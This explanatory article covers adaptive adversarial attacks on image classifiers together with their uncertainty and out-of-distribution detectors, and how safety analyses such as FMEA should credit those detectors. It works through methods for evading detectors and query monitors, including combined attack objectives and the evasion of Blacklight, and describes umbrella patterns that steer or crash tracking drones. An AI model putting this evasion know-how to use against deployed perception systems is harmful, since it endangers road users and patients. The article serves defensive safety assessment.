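# Adaptive attacks on uncertainty and out-of-distribution detectors, and the detection credit that remains

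## What detectors are for and how a safety analysis credits them

Engineers often pair a neural network with a detector, which computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm warns against relying on the network's output because the input may look unlike the training data, the network may be unsure of its answer, or somebody may have tampered with the image. A vehicle can then brake, or a physician can take a second look, so safety analysts claim a reduction in risk, called the detection credit. This credit becomes doubtful when inputs may be hostile, since an attacker who studies the detector can search for inputs that make the network wrong without raising the alarm. Security researchers call an attack designed against the whole system, including the detector, an adaptive attack. Most of the published evidence on such attacks concerns image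 classifiers.

### A wrong label and no alarm

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera network that labels the pixels of a road scene. Its classes come from Cityscapes, a collection of street images whose fixed list of object types does not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network still has to assign the dog's pixels to some class, so it labels them wrongly. If it labels them "road" with high confidence, the output looks the same to the vehicle as a correct one. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output with no alarm.

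The high confidence comes from the way a classifier ends. For an input x, the last layer computes one number per class, the logit Zᵢ(x), which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The network's answer is the class with the largest pᵢ. For example, hypothetical logits of 7 for road, 3 for person and 2 for car have exponentials of about 1,097, 20 and 7, so road gets 1,097 out of 1,124, or 98%. That is road's share among the three known classes, and the sum has no term for "none of these". Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as a normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions.

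A detector computes a score, S(x), in addition to the model's output. It raises an alarm if S(x) is above a threshold τ and otherwise accepts the output, so a high score means a suspicious input. A lower τ catches more bad inputs but also causes more unnecessary vehicle stops. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite convention, with high scores for familiar inputs, and published formulas often need a change of sign before they can be compared.

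### Three families of detector

Some detectors are networks trained to recognise tampering. They look for adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets them wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe two ways to build one. Either the classifier gets an extra class reserved for adversarial examples, or a separate network D learns to tell original images from attacked copies of them. If D outputs a logit, the score is the probability of tampering:

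S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D(x)))

The training set for D must contain attacked images, so someone has to choose in advance which attacks to include. This is a weakness, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined, including these two.

An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to express how likely the network's output is to be wrong. The cheapest one is softmax confidence, which fails on the dog for the reason just given. Two remedies make several predictions for each image. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of the network, as engineers otherwise do only in training, and runs the same image through it repeatedly. An ensemble runs the image through several separately trained networks. Either way the detector averages the sets of probabilities into p̄ᵢ(x) and can use

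S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ p̄ᵢ(x)

although the entropy or the variance of the predictions would serve as well. Suppose one network gives the dog 98% road, 1% person and 1% car, and another gives 4%, 95% and 1%. Alone they would score 0.02 and 0.05. The averages are 51%, 48% and 1%, so the ensemble scores 0.49. All of this depends on disagreement, and if every network makes the same mistake the score stays low. Cost is the other limit. Ferreira and colleagues find that methods with provably accurate uncertainty are too slow for real-time use, while the approximations either remain expensive or give estimates too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

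Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors test something else: whether an input comes from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or from a different one. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability. With the sign turned so that high means suspicious, it is the formula above for a single network, which means that one number does duty as an uncertainty estimate and as an OOD score. The energy score goes back to the logits:

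S(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Subtracting 5 from each of the three logits in the example leaves road at 98% but raises the energy from −7.02 to −2.02. An input with low logits for every class can therefore stand out by its high energy, even when one class is far ahead of the rest.

The Mahalanobis distance works one layer further back, on the vector z of features from which the last layer computes the logits. In the version that Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, set out, the detector takes from the training data a mean feature vector μₖ for each class k and one covariance matrix V for all classes. It then scores an input by its distance from the nearest mean:

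S(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The factor V⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. Lorenz and colleagues sort sixteen post-hoc detectors (add-ons to a trained classifier) by whether they use features, logits or probabilities. The classifier computes all of these from the image, so anyone who can change the image can also change the score.

The difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions matters a good deal for a safety analysis. Ferreira and colleagues argue that some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are dangerous, so testers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. The best ImageNet classifier in their survey was right on close to 91% of test images, and a perfect OOD detector could still miss all the remaining errors on that benchmark. They add that output-based scores looked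 promising on novel, corrupted and attacked inputs but seemed to perform worse when the task was to find actual model errors.

### Rates, AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives these ten invented scores.

| Source of the input | Scores S(x) |
| --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

The true and false positive rates both depend on τ. With τ at 0.40, the alarm goes off for four of the five OOD inputs (a true positive rate of 80%) and one of the five familiar inputs (a false positive rate of 20%).

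AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ varies, so it doesn't depend on any single threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, which is 0.5 for a detector that scores at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. The five OOD and five in-distribution inputs here form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.25 outscores three in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.50 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

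FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, the threshold has to accept them all, so τ rises to 0.60. The OOD inputs at 0.25 and 0.50 now pass, and FPR95 is 40%. The name confuses people because "positive" here means an input accepted as in-distribution, while in the alarm rates above it meant an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues list the complement, TPR@95TNR, which is the share of bad inputs caught and would be 60%.

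This detector has an AUROC of 0.88 but misses two in five unfamiliar inputs. A safety analysis needs the miss rate at the threshold the product will use, which AUROC does not give.

### Changing an input on purpose

Those ten inputs reached the detector as they were. An attacker edits them first, usually within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

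Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most 8. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use that budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and show that the altered images look the same to a person as the originals.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J, which measures how far the output is from the correct label y. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise J. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows for every pixel value whether a small increase or a small decrease makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε accordingly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature, starts from x₀ = x, takes many smaller steps of size α and corrects the result after each:

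xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 3, a value that starts at 100 goes to 103, 106 and then 109, which the projection moves back to 108.

Even a single fast-gradient step can damage the output of a network that performs well on test data. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, using a dataset of 131 patients with liver tumours. On test scans, its outlines had a Sørensen–Dice overlap of 0.857 with the reference, where 1 is perfect. One fast-gradient step made a change that was hardly visible in the scan but clearly spoiled the outline.

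An attacker can use the same procedure against the detector by replacing the classifier's loss J with the score S(x). This raises the score of a harmless input until it sets off the alarm. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the score of an OOD input until the detector accepts it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier work for attacking only the classifier and then treating the result as evidence about the detector.

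### What a good detection rating buys

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to list in advance what can go wrong with a product or process. A team goes through the system part by part, writes down each way a part could fail, with causes and effects, and gives every entry three ratings from 1 to 10. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a network that reads a 60 km/h sign as 120. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) rates how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection (D) is rated in reverse, from 1 for a failure that will almost surely be detected to 10 for one that will probably be missed. The traditional risk priority number is S × O × D, and the team works on the entries with the highest numbers first.

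Mercolli and colleagues apply the method to a generic hospital imaging process with a machine-learning step. They use a scale from radiation oncology, on which D = 10 means a failure has a more than 20% chance of going undetected and D = 1 means the chance is less than one in 10,000. They give a model of unknown robustness O = 3, S = 8 and D = 10, for a product of 240, the highest in their tables. They give an input outside the model's range of validity O = 2, S = 5 and D = 3, for a product of 30. Its D score is low because they expect the resulting output to look wrong.

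Adding a detector that justifies D = 3 for the non-robust model lowers the entry from 240 to 72, although the model is wrong as often as before and an undetected error is just as harmful. This reduction is the simplest form of detection credit. A detector that misses 40% of dangerous failures leaves D at 10 and gets no credit. The detector with the ten scores would miss that many if each OOD input led to such a failure.

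Mercolli and colleagues back such reductions with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine. In their process, the ML output can cause a wrong prescription only if it is faulty and the physicians fail to notice, so a better check by the physicians makes up for an unreliable model. The same reasoning supports crediting an automatic detector. But the occurrence rating of 3 depends on their "not expecting carefully crafted perturbations of the input".

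They also call the ratings subjective and doubt whether multiplying them makes sense. The car industry has since stopped doing so. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the quality centre of the German carmakers' association VDA, explains that the joint handbook with the American Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) replaces the risk priority number with an action priority of high, medium or low. A table assigns the priority from the three ratings. In extracts from a non-binding draft, shown in the slides of VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a failure of severity 5 to 8 and occurrence 4 or 5 has high priority if its detection rating is 5 or 6, and medium priority if the rating is 4 or better. High priority obliges the team to improve its controls or to document why the present ones are adequate. Frequent safety failures, with severity 9 or 10 and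 occurrence 6 or more, have high priority whatever the detection rating.

### Tests before release and monitors in operation

The handbook rates a detector that runs in the customer's car under monitoring, not detection. The draft slides from VDA QMC define the design analysis's detection rating (D) for activities "performed prior to delivery of the design for production", such as tests that might expose a flaw while engineers can still change the design. Alarms in operation come under a supplement, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response). As Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* summarises the 2019 handbook, the supplement replaces occurrence with frequency (F) and detection with monitoring (M). *J1739* (2021), the FMEA standard from the American engineering society SAE International, now has the same supplement. A campaign of attacks on a prototype could therefore improve D,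 while the OOD detector that ships with the product can only improve M. The medical example above uses one D for both.

The draft monitoring scale mostly rates how widely detection works across operating conditions and whether the system responds in time. M = 1 requires that the system always detects the failure automatically, in any operating condition, and responds in time. M = 4 requires detection and response in most operating conditions, and M = 6 in many. For the most severe failures, a detector has to be nearly perfect to change the priority much. At severity 10 and frequency 4, the draft sets the priority to high for every monitoring rating of 3 or above, while ratings 1 and 2 lead to high priority only from frequency 5.

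"In time" means within the fault tolerant time interval. The official corrections to the final handbook, in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), describe this interval as the minimum span of malfunction before a hazardous event occurs if no safety mechanism intervenes. If monitoring and response do not both happen within it, M is 10, the same as for no monitoring at all. This limit matters for dropout and ensembles, which need several passes through a network for each image, and for the choice of response. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Even an accurate detector deserves little credit if no safe action can follow its alarm.

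### Coverage depends on where the inputs come from

The corrected handbook refers readers to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, for the effectiveness of monitoring. The central notion there is diagnostic coverage. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* describes this coverage as following from the ability of safety mechanisms "to cover the potential faults". Wires break and memory cells fail for physical reasons, and the presence of a particular monitor does not change how they fail.

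For a neural network, the matching quantity is the share of dangerous failures that the detector catches. To estimate it, testers draw inputs from some source P, pick out those on which the network is dangerously wrong, and count the alarms:

coverage(P) = Pr( S(x) > τ, given that x comes from P and the output is dangerously wrong )

P is part of the definition, so the number can change with P even when nobody is attacking the detector. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a monitor's ability to find errors may vary from one threat to another, and they want testers to try each threat identified in the safety analysis. Fog and unknown animals are different sources, but each stays the same while the testers measure it, so more samples give a better estimate.

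An attacker picks x after studying S and τ. In the earlier example with ten scores and τ at 0.60, the detector caught three of the five OOD inputs. If an attacker edits those five within the budget until they score 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, all of them pass. Detection drops from 60% to 0% and AUROC from 0.88 to 0.40, which is worse than chance, even though the detector's weights, threshold and scores on familiar inputs are unchanged. A larger test set from the original source would have made the 60% estimate more precise but would not have revealed this drop.

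The fault-tree argument fails at the same point. Harm requires the network to be wrong and the detector to miss the error, so the analysis multiplies the probability of an error by the probability of a miss given an error, both estimated on P. But an attacker searches directly for an input that satisfies both conditions, and may be able to reuse it. Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, note that the car industry has often analysed safety failures and security threats separately, with different methods. When the analyses are separate, a coverage figure measured on fog and stray dogs can easily be applied to attacks too, although it is good evidence only for the conditions it was measured on. Crediting the detector against an attacker requires either measuring coverage again with inputs chosen against this particular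 detector, or proving a bound on how far its score can move within the attacker's budget.

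## Deciding what an attacker could do to the inputs

A new measurement of coverage, or a proven bound on the detector's score, holds only for a specified attacker. The assessment therefore starts with a written description of that attacker, called a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know about the network and its detector, how far they can change an input, and how the input reaches the system.

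### What the attacker may want

The goal that matters most for safety is a silent failure on demand, a wrong output that passes as trustworthy.

A second goal is to get the detector to accept an OOD input as familiar. For example, an attacker might send a photograph of a knee to a model that reads chest X-rays. The model has no right answer for a knee, so the attacker doesn't need to control the label and only has to get past the detector.

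The attacker may also want good inputs rejected. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) sort attacks on an uncertainty estimate by direction. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate, so the system's predictions look more certain than they should, which damages its integrity. An underconfidence attack raises the estimate until people disregard the system, which damages its availability. Their example is a physician who has to spend extra time on tumour outlines that were fine. Ledda and colleagues built and tested only overconfidence attacks. In a hospital, false alarms mostly waste time, but in a vehicle that brakes on every alarm they are also a safety problem.

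The last goal is to scramble the confidence scores without changing the labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the network's confidence on images it gets right and raise it on images it gets wrong. Whenever a change would flip the label, the attack shrinks the change and tries again. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier, kept its 77.67% accuracy under a fully informed attack with a budget of 0.005 of the pixel range, or little more than one of the 255 steps. But almost all of its most confident 20% of predictions were now wrong. A user who had set a strict confidence threshold to get only reliable answers would have received mostly wrong ones.

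This attack requires the attacker to know which predictions are right, a practical weakness that Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge. The attacker could get that knowledge from a second accurate model, and some attackers don't need it. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans can raise the confidence of every approval.

### How much the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner define three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and can attack them together.

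A detector that misses attacks from someone who doesn't know it exists has already failed, and one that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. Testing against a partly informed attacker is therefore useful only when a detector stops the uninformed attacker but not the fully informed one. This result is common in safety reviews, and someone will then argue that the detector still deserves credit because the weights are confidential.

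Carlini and Wagner tested that argument with substitute models. The attacker trains a copy of the system by the same method on separate data, attacks the copy with full information and then tries the resulting images on the real system. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others, which is called transferability. In the main experiments, the attacker and the defender each got half of the training set of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner measured how much distortion a successful attack needed, as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rather than setting a fixed budget.

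Carlini and Wagner first attacked a network with an extra "adversarial" class. Without knowledge of its weights, their transferred images succeeded 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3. The same procedure had the same success rate against an undefended network with a distortion of 5.1, so the defence increased the distortion by 4%. Not knowing the weights made a much larger difference, since a fully informed attack on the defended network needed a distortion of only 2.26. Carlini and Wagner estimate that people begin to notice changes to these digits at about 3.8. A person checking the transferred images might well have noticed the changes, but this is little help when nobody checks the system's inputs.

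The next detector was a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers. The attacker had the classifier but only a substitute for the detector. Images that were barely misclassified transferred 84% of the time. When the attack pushed them towards a more confident wrong answer, the rate rose to 98%, with 28% more distortion.

A density detector compares an image's features with those of training images from the predicted class and flags the image if few are close. When the defender kept 95% of the training data and the attacker had the other 5%, the attack succeeded with the same distortion as the fully informed one. The fully informed attack had started from a random sample of only 100 training images, so keeping the rest secret did little to stop the attacker. Attacks also transferred to a dropout detector, though attacks on that detector already needed more distortion.

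These partial-knowledge figures all come from MNIST, and the density detector did not work on colour images even against unaware attackers. More importantly, the substitutes shared the target's design and training method. Attackers who have to guess the design do worse. Galil and El-Yaniv used two sets of substitutes to attack an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks. Before the attack, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.4%. With a budget of 0.005, substitutes of the same type raised it to 27.9%. The attack was weaker with substitutes of other types, but it still badly damaged the confidence scores, raising the error rate to 18.2%.

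So confidential weights justify hardly any detection credit. A confidential architecture may justify a little credit, but only while it stays confidential, and no one can guarantee that for long once the product is on open sale.

### What the attacker can change, and how often

The attacker's budget depends on the kind of access. An attacker who submits files can alter every pixel, so the usual limit ε on the size of the changes makes sense. But if no person looks at the input, the attacker has no reason to keep the changes invisible, and the analyst should also test larger ones.

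An attacker who places an object in front of a camera can print any pattern on it, changing pixels by far more than 8/255, but can't alter the rest of the scene. The pattern also has to work from various distances and angles and in changing light.

An attacker who can only query the system is also limited by the number of queries, their price, and the risk of losing the account. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes these attackers, who adapt each query to the last answer, from those who rely only on transfer and send the target no queries before the attack. A defender who monitors queries therefore can't see a transfer attack being prepared.

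### Attackers who can only send queries

Without access to the parameters, an attacker can't compute a gradient, but they can estimate one by sending many slightly different copies of an image and seeing which changes move the answer the right way. This takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and a system that screens for harmful content would flag many of them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a flagged query is worse for the attacker than an ordinary one because it can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They found that existing attacks would trigger a great many flags, and their redesigned versions cut the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Building attacks that are more effective under realistic constraints on queries remains, in their view, an open problem.

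A service can also watch for the copies. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed monitors that store past queries and react when a new one is too similar. One of the strongest, Blacklight, keeps a fingerprint of each image and rejects near-duplicates from any account. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that all six standard attacks it tested had a 0% success rate against Blacklight.

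Then they let the attacker learn from the rejections by adjusting the random noise added to the copies until the monitor lets enough of them pass, and replacing any copy that it still rejects. With this change, the best attack on Blacklight succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of 1,540 queries, and on 100% of ImageNet images after 10,551. At the prices of online services, the added queries cost between $1 and $18. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the monitor beforehand, or even whether there was one.

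*You Only Query Once* (2021) describes an attack that avoids near-duplicates by sending each image only once. It gradually builds a single perturbation that fooled ImageNet classifiers on more than 60–70% of images. The tests had no monitor in place, so this figure gives only a rough idea of how well such an attack might work against a monitored service.

These monitors examine the history of queries, whereas the detectors in a failure analysis usually score one input at a time. There is little evidence on query-only attacks against single-input detectors. The closest example is the black-box attack by Galil and El-Yaniv, which uses only the target's labels and takes its gradients from a substitute. Against a single ResNet-50, it raised the average error rate among accepted predictions from 7.0% to 43.7%, again with a budget of 0.005. The substitute was an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks,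 so this attacker had guessed the architecture correctly.

### Physical objects and monitored perception

Vehicles and drones often check one source of information against another. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on autonomous driving, counts six of nine defences as consistency checks like this. To get past such a check, an attacker has to fool the perception network and keep the second source in agreement with it.

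*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. It attacks a drone that follows a person and keeps a fixed distance by holding the box around that person at a constant size. A pattern on an umbrella makes the tracking network draw the box too small, so the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* optimises the pattern against the tracker alone and then against the tracker and its monitors together.

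| Input | PercepGuard alarm rate | VOGUES alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person without umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with a plain umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Pattern optimised against the tracker only | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern optimised against tracker and monitor | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard checks whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian, and it raised almost no alarms against the adaptive pattern. VOGUES also uses an object detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It still raised alarms about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. Tuning it to ignore ordinary umbrellas would probably remove much of the remaining detection. Evading the monitors lowered the attack's success rate against the tracker by at most about ten percentage points.

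Xie and colleagues measured these alarm rates on recorded videos with the pattern added by computer. They also tested printed umbrellas outdoors, but no monitor was running in any of those tests. With patterns designed to keep working as the drone approaches, the drone closed to within half a metre in every run with both trackers they tried, although a person carried it along the ground for safety. The team also used the umbrellas to capture or crash commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect.

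*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), from Qualcomm, reports a result more favourable to the defender. It compares the objects that two networks find in the same road image, one by drawing boxes and the other by outlining shapes. The score is the share of objects on which both networks agree about place and type. The paper then tests a fully informed attack, with a budget of 16/255, that tries to make both networks wrong in the same way. The attack ruined both outputs, but it also lowered agreement from 0.91 to 0.52, so the monitor still separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.95.

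That is a good result against an attack that tries to spoil the whole image, but an attacker on the road may only want to hide one pedestrian. If both networks missed the same person and agreed on everything else, the score would be perfect. Chen and colleagues also detected a printed attack on a stop sign in real time, but they had optimised the print against the box-drawing network alone.

*AdvSerial* (2026) describes physical patterns that attack roadside pedestrian detectors while avoiding the sharp local features that usually make patches detectable. The patch detector NapGuard flagged only one of 525 real-world images. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a traffic cone shaped to fool a camera and a laser scanner at once. On a miniature road, the system missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 with a different laser-scanner network. This is evidence against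 counting a second sensor as an independent check, though the study didn't include a separate monitor. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of patch defences, finds that adaptive attacks easily bypass SAC, while PAD holds up against them.

None of these studies shows a printed object defeating both a perception network and a live monitor. The recorded-video results make it likely that such an attack is possible, and an analyst would need to test it before claiming otherwise.

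Fooling the network in some frames does not necessarily cause an accident. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) looked at five stop-sign attacks that succeeded about 45% of the time against the object detector. None made the vehicle run a stop sign at the usual speeds for such roads. The attacks were weakest close to the sign, so the software was always tracking the sign before the last point at which the car could brake in time.

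### Three systems and their attackers

The descriptions below are illustrations, and a real one would name the interfaces and people involved.

| | Sealed factory camera | Road vehicle | Medical upload service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Only the parts that pass the lens | Objects, signs and clothing near the road | Image files and repeated queries |
| Knowledge to assume | Little, unless staff or suppliers are involved | Full, after purchase and reverse engineering | Design known, weights perhaps not |
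| Budget | Surface of a part | Any pattern on a limited area | Every pixel, thousands of queries |
| Main goals | A flawed part accepted | A missed object, or braking for no reason | A wrong finding accepted, reviewers swamped, confidence scrambled |

The factory camera sits in a locked housing and sends its images by cable to a computer with no outside connection. If the plant makes its own parts, there may be no attacker, and the coverage measured on ordinary inputs can be used unchanged. The document should then list the conditions this depends on, such as who holds the key and how software updates arrive. A supplier who profits when flawed parts pass could be an attacker, because they could treat the surface and learn from returned parts which treatments worked. An employee who can alter image files is a different problem, since that person could probably switch off the alarm as well.

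Secrecy is a poor assumption for the vehicle's network. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracking network, and the same argument applies to cars. This assumption is cautious, because their patterns were much less effective on other networks. The simpler umbrella pattern succeeded 34% of the time on average against the tracker it was made for and 13% against others. But if thousands of cars run the same software, an attacker needs to do the work only once. The description should also include how long and from what distance the object has to work, given how the stop-sign attacks failed.

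The upload service has the most exposed inputs of the three. Its users control the file completely, and an attacker can open an account and experiment. A limit of 8/255 is reasonable if a radiologist looks at each image, but nothing enforces it if the model's answer goes straight into a record. If the service shows rejections, the attacker learns when an attempt has failed, which is the signal that Feng and colleagues exploited. Quietly passing flagged images to a physician would withhold that signal, but the scrambling attack would still work because it needs only the labels. Involving physicians this way would also give attackers a direct way to waste their time.

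## Building an attack that fools the classifier and its detector together

Once the threat model is written down, a tester has to act as the attacker it describes. If that attacker knows the whole system, the tester must find a single input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Having to fool the detector too can add almost no difficulty.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose an input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, instead of an image. The classifier computes the sum 3x₁ + x₂ and answers "stop sign" if it is positive and "no sign" otherwise. The two numbers are nearly equal in familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs where |x₁ − x₂| exceeds 0.5. The attacker starts from (1, 1), where the sum is 4 and the difference is 0.

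An attacker who ignores the detector takes the shortest route to a sum of 0. Since x₁ counts three times as much as x₂, this route lowers x₁ three times as much and ends at (−0.2, 0.6), a distance of √(1.2² + 0.4²), or 1.265. The classifier now outputs "no sign", but the difference is 0.8, which sets off the alarm.

An attacker who knows the detector looks for the nearest point with a sum of 0 and a difference of at most 0.5. When the sum is 0, x₂ = −3x₁, so the difference is 4|x₁| and x₁ can't go below −0.125. The nearest such point is (−0.125, 0.375), at a distance of √(1.125² + 0.625²), or 1.287. The classifier gets this point wrong and the detector doesn't flag it, though it is only 1.7% farther away than the nearest point that fools the classifier alone.

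A test with only the first attack would have given this detector a perfect score. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much. If the detector allowed no difference, the attacker would move the input to (0, 0), a distance of 1.414, which is only 12% more than in the unaware attack. The detector would also reject nearly every genuine input.

### One objective for both goals

Real networks have no such neat solution. Attackers instead follow the gradient of a single function that is small when the change is small, the label is wrong and the detector's score is low:

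minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) )

The first term is the distance, ℓ is a classification loss, and ℓ_D is a detection loss that falls as the score drops towards the threshold. The constant c weights the two losses against the distance. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search. If the size of the change has a fixed limit, the attacker can drop the distance term and use PGD's projection step to enforce the limit.

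For the classification loss, the attacker picks a wrong class t and measures how far it is behind:

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The road image from earlier has logits of 7 for road, 3 for person and 2 for car. If the target is "person", the loss starts at 7 − 3 = 4 and reaches 0 when the "person" logit equals the highest other logit. It stops falling at −κ, so making the model more confident in the wrong answer than κ requires does not lower the loss.

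The detection loss depends on the detector. When the detector is a separate network with logit D(x), Carlini and Wagner avoid a second loss altogether by treating "detected" as one more class. For N ordinary classes, they define a combined function G:

G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x), where n = N

If D(x) is 0.5 for the road image, the extra entry is 1.5 × 7 = 10.5, which is larger than every ordinary class's logit, so G outputs "detected". If D(x) is −0.5, the entry is 3.5 and G outputs "road". As long as the largest logit is positive, G outputs "detected" exactly when D(x) is above 0. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack on G with "person" as the target, and any image that succeeds is both misclassified and accepted by the detector. G is also roughly linear in the logits, which keeps the loss on a scale that gradient descent can handle.

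### Ten detectors under attack

With objectives like these, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors. Among the detectors trained on attacked images, the classifier with an extra class for such images caught 98.5% of the images from a strong unaware attack on MNIST, and the separate detection network caught 98%. When the same attack targeted the whole system, it succeeded every time. The average distortion rose only from 2.05 without a defence to 2.26 with the extra class and 2.31 with the separate network. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors were weak even against unaware attacks, since catching 70% of attacked images meant rejecting 40% of clean ones.

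The detector that reads the classifier's inner layers performs very differently depending on the attack, even when the attack isn't adapted to the defence. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. An attack on G then evaded it completely. The distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images still looked the same as the originals.

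The density detector, which looks for similar training images, did better on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example and then lowered a detection loss that reaches zero once the image's density exceeds the median of the training images. This raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81 and made some of the changes visible. On CIFAR-10, an image from an attack that ignored the detector had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, so the attacker didn't need to evade the detector in those cases.

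Another detector relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST digit images. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Attacked digits contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns, so the detector flagged images that did. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the blank border around the digits. The last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in genuine images but which ordinary attacks change slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by keeping the amounts of these patterns unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no blank border, and attacked CIFAR-10 images showed no detectable difference from genuine ones.

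The remaining detectors did no better:

- Classifying digits from only their first 25 principal components made a simple network almost three times as hard to fool, but an ordinary convolutional network without any defence was harder to fool still.
- A detector that applied principal component analysis to the inner layers rejected 92% of clean MNIST images when Carlini and Wagner trained it on their stronger attack.
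- Blurring the image removed 80% of unaware attacks that had only just succeeded. It is equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network, and attacking the network with that layer included required no extra distortion.
- A statistical test compared a whole batch of attacked images with genuine ones. It found no difference with 100 MNIST images or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The tenth detector uses dropout, and it was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken.

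### Bad scales, rounding and noise

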